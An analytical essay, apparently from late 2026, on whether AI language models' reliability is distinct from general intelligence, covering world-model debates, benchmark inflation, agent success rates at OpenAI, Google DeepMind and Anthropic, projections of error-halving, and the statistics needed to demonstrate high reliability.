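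Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, considers world models key to reaching AGI, according to Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025). In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that making neural networks larger would not make them truthful or give them real comprehension. He wanted developers to combine them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules.

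LeCun puts more of the blame on text. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022, he pointed out that everyone knows an object on a table will move when the table is pushed. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, is one of several prominent researchers now developing world models, a movement that Goldman (2026) describes in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*.

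LeCun's example failed as a prediction, because chatbots were soon answering the question about the table correctly. He could reply that they had picked up the answer without understanding it. A harder test is to put a model in a world it has never read about. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, which seems hard to do without forming some model of each game. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, cautions that the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

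The results of 2026 give Marcus mixed support. The largest models still make confident errors, and they showed no visible gain after a year of development on *HalluWorld*'s hardest descriptions of simulated worlds. Most wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misperceived pictures, including misjudged positions and paths, which are the kind of errors a poor model of space would cause. But the best model passed more than nine in ten of that exam's families of reworded and rearranged questions. The Riemann proof supports both sides. Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus favours, but a language model had to write the proof, which no symbolic system had found by itself.

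A strange error is weak evidence of a missing world model because it could have many other causes. A model may miscount letters because it processes text in chunks rather than letter by letter, or make up a person's birthday because its training rewarded guessing. A world model would fix neither problem. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from general knowledge of how the world works.

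Testing a model under changed conditions gives better evidence than counting its errors under familiar ones. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that could navigate Manhattan until researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets, after which its performance collapsed. A model with a consistent street map could have found a way round, but this one had only conflicting guesses about what to do at each corner. Its low error rate on the normal streets was therefore misleading about what it knew. The experiment doesn't show that large general-purpose models work the same way, but it does show that accuracy under familiar conditions doesn't prove that a model understands them.

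Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that a large language model "already has a very good world model" and that researchers don't understand how it works. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, these models lack a way to update their world model in real time. On this view, some errors come from an outdated world model rather than a missing one.

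Marcus and LeCun name a missing part that developers can try to build, but another version of the argument does not. *A bad definition of AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a hairdresser who cuts a customer's hair exactly as requested and then says that it looks awful. The essay argues that similarly odd behaviour by language models shows that they lack something most people have, though it is hard to say what. Because the missing part is not identified, the argument doesn't predict which errors should disappear once a developer supplies that part, so no experiment could count against the argument.

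### Reliability as a limit on usefulness

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan treat reliability as separate from accuracy and as something developers must work on directly. They say the gap between the two could be one reason AI agents have had only gradual effects on the economy while excelling on tests. How much the gap matters depends on the job. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name is only a nuisance, because a programmer reviews its work, but an agent with erratic output could not safely run an industrial plant. In creative writing, consistency can even be a fault, because people want different stories.

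A small change in reliability can determine whether an agent is worth using. Suppose an agent saves a company $5 on each invoice it handles correctly and costs $200 for each one it gets wrong.

- At 97% accuracy, the average result is 0.97 × $5 − 0.03 × $200, a loss of $1.15 per invoice.
- At 99% accuracy, it is 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $200, a gain of $2.95.

The company would be right to reject the 97% agent and use the 99% one, but it would have little reason to think that the 99% agent is much more intelligent.

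AISI lists reliability among the barriers to AGI. This is largely a matter of definition, because AISI uses "AGI" to mean systems that could automate most cognitive work. A system whose errors stop people from handing over that work is not AGI in this sense. The underlying report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, describes AI as of September 2025. AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect larger language models to be enough for AGI, so views like LeCun's had little weight in the report.

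Some parts of reliability are easier to separate from intelligence than others. Engineering can often improve consistency. For example, taking the majority answer from several runs makes the output steadier without making the model more intelligent. Robustness to rewording is harder to separate from intelligence, because there is reason to doubt that an agent understood a request if it can carry it out in one wording but not in another.

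Predictability also seems to be partly a mental ability. AISI says that confident errors suggest a lack of "meta-awareness", or awareness of how much one knows. It says this matters because real decisions often involve calculated risks. An investor who can't tell a strong hunch from a weak one will make bad decisions even if most of the hunches are right. Improving a model's judgement of its own knowledge would therefore make it more reliable and modestly more intelligent.

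### The calculator and the theorem prover

We can test whether two abilities are the same by looking for each without the other. Neurologists have done this with patients who have brain injuries. Some can understand speech but hardly produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. Neither pattern could occur if speaking and understanding were a single ability.

Reliability and intelligence also don't always occur together. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, but it can do only arithmetic. OpenAI described a question-and-answer database with a calculator that never hallucinates, but that system is hardly more general. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) that nobody concludes that a calculator understands mathematics because it solves equations faster than people. Language models, by contrast,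 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, yet models from the same period still get some elementary questions wrong.

The calculator shows that a low error rate is not enough for general intelligence, and the theorem-proving models show that a system can solve very hard problems without being dependable on easy ones. No single score can therefore measure both reliability and capability. AISI's list of barriers supports this. In 2025, most of the experts it interviewed considered a lack of original insight a major shortcoming of AI. Models then made large advances on open mathematical problems while still making elementary mistakes.

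But these examples do not show that a general intelligence can be unreliable. That would require a system that everyone agreed was generally intelligent and that also made many errors, and people dispute whether today's models qualify. Hassabis regards reliability as necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Both the calculator and the theorem prover are consistent with that view, since he can say that the theorem-proving models are brilliant but not yet general.

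A better example is a seven-year-old, who gets sums wrong, misremembers events and states mistaken beliefs with great confidence, but can learn almost any subject and cope with new situations. Though unreliable, the child has general intelligence if that means the capacity to learn and adapt, but not yet if it means the proficiency of a well-educated adult, which requires becoming more reliable. So the dispute between Hassabis and Amodei is partly about which of these two things "general intelligence" means.

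Separate properties can also tend to rise together, as height and weight do. Better reasoning, for example, lets a model check its own work, which makes it both more capable and more dependable. A fall in errors can therefore be evidence of growing intelligence, but the strength of that evidence depends on what caused the fall.

### What different causes of improvement show

The table below uses invented figures to show how four changes could each cut a model's false answers from 40 to 20 per 100 test questions. It gives the number of correct answers under three conditions.

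| What changed | Correct on the test | Correct without search | Correct on unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (40 false answers) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The model abstains more | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The model can search | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| The developer trained it on similar questions | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| The model is more competent in general | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The number of false answers alone does not distinguish the last four rows. Only the last row shows a gain in every column, as progress toward general intelligence should.

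GPT-6 Astra gave far fewer false answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Its score on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability stayed at 61, and it did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, according to Live Science. It improved greatly on some other tests, though. Declining to answer more often benefits users, but it is only slight evidence that the model is more intelligent.

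Abstaining well takes some ability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed it, since almost all the answers it withheld would have been false. But its predecessor may have had the same information about which answers were likely to be false and lacked only the training to act on it. In that case, the newer model would behave better but be no better at recognizing its own errors.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the use of search to compensate for weak memory a "capability contortion", so they turn tools off when they test for hallucination. If AGI means the ability to do jobs, one could fairly object that people use libraries and notebooks too, and that an employer cares about the whole system, not just the model. Their case is stronger for memory of experiences, because a search engine retrieves facts from a database but does not record what a user said last week. They test this kind of memory by giving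 a model a story and asking about it after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, without tools. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing new memories.

A proof checker removes errors from the final result, but not from the attempts before it. The Riemann proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability, because nobody could write a valid one by luck, but almost no evidence of how often the model errs. Checkers may also make models' abilities more uneven. AISI explains that checkable answers give developers a clear training signal, so models improve faster in mathematics and coding than in work that calls for judgement.

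GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software than with the special adapter. According to Business Standard, the standard software deletes the model's reasoning after every move, whereas the adapter let the model keep it. The model was the same in both runs, so progress in the model can't explain the difference. The higher score may still be the better guide to what Astra can do, because a person who forgot each attempt before making the next would also do badly. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies.

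Companies can also improve a score by running a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts or more computing power and reporting the best result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspected this "benchmaxxing" when OpenAI revised its published figures for Astra. Live Science reports that OpenAI changed the model's hallucination rate on its internal tests from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Both figures are well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.2%, so the rate clearly fell, but the revisions make it hard to tell by how much.

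Riemer and Peter compare developers to students cramming for an exam. The best early score they report on Humanity's Last Exam was o1's 8%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 38.3% within about a year. They take this to mean only that models have become better at the kinds of question the exam contains. Some rise was also likely from the start, because the exam's creators had rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer.

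*A Definition of AGI* recommends checking for such cramming by rewording the questions, or asking similar ones, and seeing whether the score drops. Open problems are a more demanding check, because no developer can train a model on an answer that nobody has found. The proofs of 2026 are therefore evidence against the claim that models improve only at the tests, but they are less informative about other subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the higher scores and the new proofs may largely reflect the same gain in mathematical ability. That gain would not necessarily make a model better at managing a project or calming an angry customer.

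## Will reliability keep improving?

Language models will very probably keep making fewer errors, but the evidence doesn't show whether errors will soon be rare enough for high-stakes work without supervision. Researchers who expect slow progress assume that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as the last, and that gains on benchmarks lead to smaller gains in real workplaces. Those who expect fast progress assume that reliability rises with general ability and that AI is already speeding up AI research. In 2026 OpenAI's agents improved quickly on tasks that take a person several hours, but the length of the tasks they could finish 80% of the time seems to have grown much more slowly.

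### The effort each nine takes

Rabanser and colleagues expect poor reliability to limit the use of agents unless developers work on reliability directly. They think that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, is about as hard to gain as the last, and that agents are not on course to reach the three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) that high-stakes autonomous work needs.

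Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, described the same pattern in self-driving cars on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, calling it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and each additional nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. He also recalled a faultless ride in a Waymo car around 2014, about six years before the company opened a driverless service to the general public.

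One reason to expect this pattern is that developers have to find failures before they can fix them. To collect 100 failures, they need about 1,000 attempts from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, 10,000 at 99% and 100,000 at 99.9%. Developers also fix the common failures first, so each later fix tends to prevent fewer. But the comparison with cars may be too pessimistic for software agents. A company can run 100,000 simulated customer-service calls in parallel, whereas a car has to drive on real roads to encounter unexpected situations.

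Rabanser and colleagues give reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments so that their expectations could not influence it. Accuracy might also rise so high that unpredictable failures stop mattering. This could soon happen for an agent that sorts email, where a 1% error rate is tolerable, but not for one that moves money.

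Reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. In the straight-line projection, it reaches 100% in about three years. The researchers reject that projection, and a straight line is implausible near the top of the scale because the last failures would have to be as easy to eliminate as the first.

### Halving times and dates

Cutting errors tenfold takes about 3.3 halvings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Going from 90% to 99.9% success cuts failures a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, so it takes about 6.6 halvings. How soon an agent reaches 99.9% depends on how long each halving takes.

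The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts, based on the assumptions that an agent succeeds at 90% of some set of tasks in December 2026 and that its failure rate keeps halving at a steady pace.

| Success rate | Halvings needed | If failures halve every 4 months | If failures halve every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3 | early 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 99.9% | 6.6 | early 2029 | summer 2033 |
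| 99.999% | 13.3 | spring 2031 | spring 2040 |

Karpathy's estimate for Tesla implies a halving time of six to nine months, between the two columns.

If the halving time is steady, every nine takes equally long. The Princeton researchers' assumption implies the same thing if the amount of research stays constant, so both columns are compatible with it. But their assumption is about effort, so the dates also depend on how much effort developers can apply each year. If a nine takes two years at today's pace and AI then doubles the pace of research, the next nine will take one year. Someone can therefore accept the march of nines and still expect high reliability soon.

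### Success rates in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI publishes the most detailed record of how agents do on real work. It uses a language-model agent to judge whether coding agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

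The results varied widely by type of work. Some of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
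| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

A researcher who knows these figures can delegate monitoring to the agents and still do the coding personally. But even at monitoring, the agents failed about one time in five, so they had not reached 90% reliability on any of this work.

The rise from 23% to 46% gives very different rates of progress depending on the measure. The success rate doubled in seven months. The failure rate fell from 77% to 54%, a cut of less than a third, and at that pace it would halve about every 14 months. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a doubling every 4.6 months.

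If failures on these tasks keep halving every 14 months, agents will reach 99% success in 2033. If the odds of success keep doubling every 4.6 months, they will reach it in 2029. Once failures are rare, doubling the odds is almost the same as halving the failures, so these two projections roughly match the 12-month and 4-month columns above. Two data points aren't enough to show which projection is right. Extrapolating the odds is reasonable, since METR's success curve has the same mathematical form, but it assumes that the last few failures will be no harder to eliminate than the first.

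The rise may not come entirely from better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could bias the success rate upward if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more suitable work, or downward if they delegate harder work as the agents improve.

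In its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

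Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, Infobae reports. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful to an expert who can recognise failures and try again. AI could therefore speed up research long before it is dependable, including research on making it dependable.

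### Human steering at Google DeepMind

AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code in 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The share of changes that engineers delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, though a person still reviewed every change before release.

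The delegated share is an imperfect measure of reliability. An engineer may take part because the agent would otherwise fail, or because the engineer has an unwritten preference about the design. The share could also rise because managers encourage delegation. Still, a company that trusted its agents to work unsupervised would presumably delegate more than one change in eight.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also said that rollbacks, in which engineers restore an earlier version of a program after a bug or other problem, had fallen by a third, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. This is encouraging because rollbacks are real failures rather than wrong answers on a test. But the drop reflects the combined work of engineers, agents and reviewers, so the agents themselves may have improved by more or less than a third.

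### Naam's case against the benchmark forecasts

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues that forecasters have greatly overestimated what agents can do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some tools were faulty.

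Naam compared these lengths with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In METR's data, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. Extending that relationship to the newest models gives horizons of roughly six to nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, overestimated the real figures by a factor of more than 100.

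Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, while OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers' work. Someone who knows the work well might finish up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but says it can't explain a factor of 33 or 41. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three to four times. METR's benchmark horizons double about every 110 days, and at that pace agents would close the remaining gap in six or seven months.

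The growth rate of real-world horizons matters more than their current gap with benchmark horizons. If both doubled equally fast, agents at work would trail the benchmarks by a fixed period of about a year and a half, even without the tenfold correction. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

A rough calculation supports this. A curve like METR's can convert OpenAI's success rates for the two groups of tasks into time horizons, if all tasks in a group are assumed to have the same length, near the group's middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

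| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length completed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, but the 80% horizon grew by only 1.3. The curve of success against task length became flatter because success on long tasks rose so much, which implies that the agents were still failing at a fair share of short ones. This makes sense if many failures depend on the kind of work rather than its length. An agent that is bad at writing code to run models will fail at ten-minute jobs as well as four-hour ones.

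The 80% figures are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, so worse results on long tasks would have made the agents look more reliable on short ones. Naam's estimate is better evidence because it uses OpenAI's results for more task lengths, but it also depends on which tasks the researchers chose to delegate.

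Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who argued that exponential growth on METR's tasks and other benchmarks suggests very short timelines. The chart weakens that inference, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are inaccurate for the tasks they contain, and Naam says they may be accurate within those limits.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent progress in coding to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check the model's code. If he is right, reliability should keep rising quickly where a program can check the result and more slowly elsewhere. The low success rate on OpenAI's code for running models doesn't quite fit this prediction, because programs can test code, though perhaps not everything that matters about it.

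### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence for faster progress comes from the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to unreleased models' test results, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

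The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, while stressing how uncertain that number was.

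In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, the project finishes less than twice as fast.

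Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

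Naam offers other explanations for the acceleration. Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the speedup. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this second explanation, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

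The other leading companies have reported smaller changes, although they measured them differently.

| Company | Comparison | Recent pace, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own index, after October 2025 and before | 1.9 times |
| Google DeepMind | Its own index of 92 tests, after April 2026 and before | 1.3 times, not statistically significant |
| OpenAI | Its version of the Epoch index since August 2025, and Epoch's own estimate since late 2024 | 1.2 times |

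Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. Six weeks later, the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google released several models between the two statements, so both could be accurate. But an index built on 92 tests is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview.

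None of these indexes measures reliability directly. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Under the rule of thumb Naam describes, OpenAI's reported gain of 16.4 points a year should double the 80% horizon every three to four months, but the company's agents' results on real tasks suggest a much slower pace. Faster growth in an index is therefore good evidence that models will solve harder problems but only moderate evidence that they will become reliable.

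### How long the acceleration could last

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks progress could speed up further. He tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Past improvements in that score have brought abilities nobody had forecast, including OpenAI's run of mathematical results. Pachocki wrote that a surge of advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He attributed the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

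Better prediction should reduce errors that come from missing knowledge, but not necessarily the habit of guessing.

Progress may slow because it has relied on advantages that AI companies can use up only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that the world's supply of AI computing power has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. It could grow that fast because chip factories already made tens of millions of graphics chips a year and could switch to AI, and because vast amounts of text were already in digital form. METR's review is compatible with this argument because it concerns why Anthropic sped up, not what sustains the underlying rate of progress.

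Slower growth in the supply of computing power could affect reliability in particular, because several ways of reducing errors use more computing for each answer. These include reasoning for longer, running a task several times and having a second model check the work. If chips became scarce, companies would have to choose between reducing errors and serving more users.

### How past forecasts turned out

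Forecasters have more often been too cautious about AI than too bold. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". The general public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

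Predictions that progress was about to level off have also failed. Early in 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth would probably flatten. The next model released had a time horizon well above their curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The essay compares the missed forecast to years of official forecasts that solar power's growth was about to slow. All exponential growth ends eventually, but knowing this doesn't help predict when.

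These results are only indirect evidence about reliability. FrontierMath and METR's horizon at 50% success both measure how hard a problem a model can solve. A forecaster could have underestimated progress on both and still been right that agents would have trouble reaching 99% and 99.9% reliability.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for past caution. In January 2026, a METR researcher forecast that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and the researcher raised the guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. The tasks had become harder by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but the original forecast looks much closer than the revised one.

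According to the same post, METR's set then had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The researcher suggests that agents that could consistently do tasks of about 80 hours might be able to manage projects of any size, because people usually divide large projects into smaller pieces. That argument depends on consistency, since errors in unchecked pieces would compound.

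Some researchers expect a much longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These estimates leave room for many years in which AI does brilliant work but people are still needed. Full automation requires more reliability than brilliant work does, because by definition no person is left to catch the mistakes.

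### What each side should expect by the end of 2027

The projections below assume that the trends of 2026 continue until December 2027. They are not forecasts by the companies or by any of the people above.

| Measure | Latest figure | If gains are fast | If gains are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 46% | 87% | 73% |
| Length of OpenAI task completed 80% of the time | about 16 minutes | 2.5 to 4 hours | about 27 minutes |
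| Google DeepMind's code changes fully delegated to agents | 11.9% | 48% | 25% |

In the top row, the odds of success keep doubling every 4.6 months in the fast case, and failures keep halving every 14 months in the slow case. For the 80% horizon, the fast case uses Naam's rule of thumb with gains of 14 to 16.4 index points a year, and the slow case uses the growth calculated from OpenAI's data. For Google, the delegated share keeps growing by the same proportion in the fast case and by the same number of percentage points in the slow case.

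The two views differ most over the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% on two-to-four-hour tasks would fit either view, especially if OpenAI's researchers kept changing which tasks they delegate. But if agents could finish a three-hour research task four times out of five, Naam's claim that the gap is widening would be wrong. If they still failed one in five half-hour tasks, the index would be a poor guide to dependable work.

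People who expect AI to automate research have made bolder predictions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If people at both companies are still choosing most research directions and correcting most of the agents' work in December 2027, those timelines will have been too short. Erdil's forecast is harder to test because a 20% chance by 2029 is compatible with almost anything that happens in 2027.

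Rabanser and colleagues' view implies that agents will remain well short of 99.9% reliability on open-ended work. They reject a straight-line projection in which agents close about 60% of the remaining gap to perfect reliability by the end of 2027. A gain of that size on new models would count strongly against their view that reliability lags behind. It would not settle how hard it is to reach 99% or 99.9%, since an agent could make a large gain by improving from 60% to 90%.

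Both sides could also be right about different work. Agents might reach 99% reliability at monitoring training runs, which is repetitive and makes failures easy to see, and still fail at a third of the jobs that depend on a colleague's unstated preferences. Companies would then hand the monitoring over to agents completely and keep people on the other jobs.

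## Which measurements would show real progress?

To show that a model is 99.9% reliable, a tester needs it to complete about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, and needs an answer key with almost no mistakes. Few current tests meet both conditions. The most useful measure depends on the decision being made. Someone who reviews every draft from a writing tool needs to know how long the reviewing takes, while a forecaster needs tests that stay comparable for years.

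### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent fails a share f of some kind of task. If a tester picks n such tasks independently, the agent's chance of completing them all is (1 − f)^n. After n successes in a row, the tester can ask how high f could be before such a run became implausible. The usual cut-off is a chance of 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05  
f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and also use it for rare side effects in drug trials.

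| Reliability to show | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 |
| One failure in a billion | 3 billion |

The smaller the test, the higher the error rate a model could have despite a perfect score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of whether models produce harmful text. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions, so a model with a perfect score could still have an error rate as high as about 0.55%.

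A single failure makes the test much longer. In an example from *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures and 77 with one. The stricter standard of 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 3,000 trials with no failures, about 4,700 with one, and about 17,000 with ten. Testers should expect some failures, because even an agent that fails on average once in 2,000 tasks has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without one.

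Measuring a failure rate precisely takes far more trials than showing that it is below some limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that about 10 million runs are needed to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate. Each new model also needs its own trials, so a company that spent months running 300,000 trials might finish after the developer had replaced the model.

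Mathematical proof can replace most of the trials needed to test an ordinary program. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines proof with trials. Suppose a proof rules out failure on every input except a group that comes up one time in a million. If the program fails on one in 1,000 inputs from that group, it fails only once in a billion overall, so 3,000 trials on that group without a failure give as much assurance as 3 billion on all inputs. This could help with code that a model writes, but nobody can yet prove that a chatbot's medical advice is correct.

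### Why repeating a few tasks is not enough

Running 30 tasks 100 times each also gives 3,000 trials, but they are not independent. If every trial succeeds, the agent is evidently dependable on those 30 tasks. It might still fail every time on up to about 10% of other tasks of the same kind, because the tester has sampled only 30.

The same limit applies to the agent tests described earlier. If an agent completed each of Thinkingbox's 507 office tasks correctly in all 20 runs, it would appear 99.97% reliable, but it could still be unable to do about 0.6% of such tasks. The Princeton study used 26 airline tasks, so an agent with a perfect record there could still be unable to do about 11% of such tasks.

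Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how much repetition helps. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(V + W/K)/n

V is the variance in the model's success rate between questions, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Repeating questions reduces only W's contribution to the error in the average score. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. In that case, asking 100 questions any number of times gives no more precision than asking 300 questions once each.

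Questions that share material cause a similar problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error for Anthropic's models, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

A narrow test can miss most of a model's failures. Kim and colleagues used school maths problems, each in about 100,000 versions. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came when a certain fraction was 2/7, so a test without that value would have missed them. Taking a majority vote over many answers did not remove these failures, because the model made the same mistake repeatedly.

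Testing failure-prone versions more heavily, as Kim and colleagues did, gives a fair estimate only if the tester weights the results by how common each version is. On another problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on an estimated 0.025% of versions and the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, even after a majority vote over 16 answers. Both accuracies round to 100%, but the Qwen model fails 2.4 times as often. The method requires thousands of versions with known answers, which are easy to generate for arithmetic but hard to generate for legal advice.

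### When the answer key is wrong

If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. The test therefore can't show 99.9% reliability, however many questions it has. A model can score above 95% only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, which would suggest that it had been exposed to the key.

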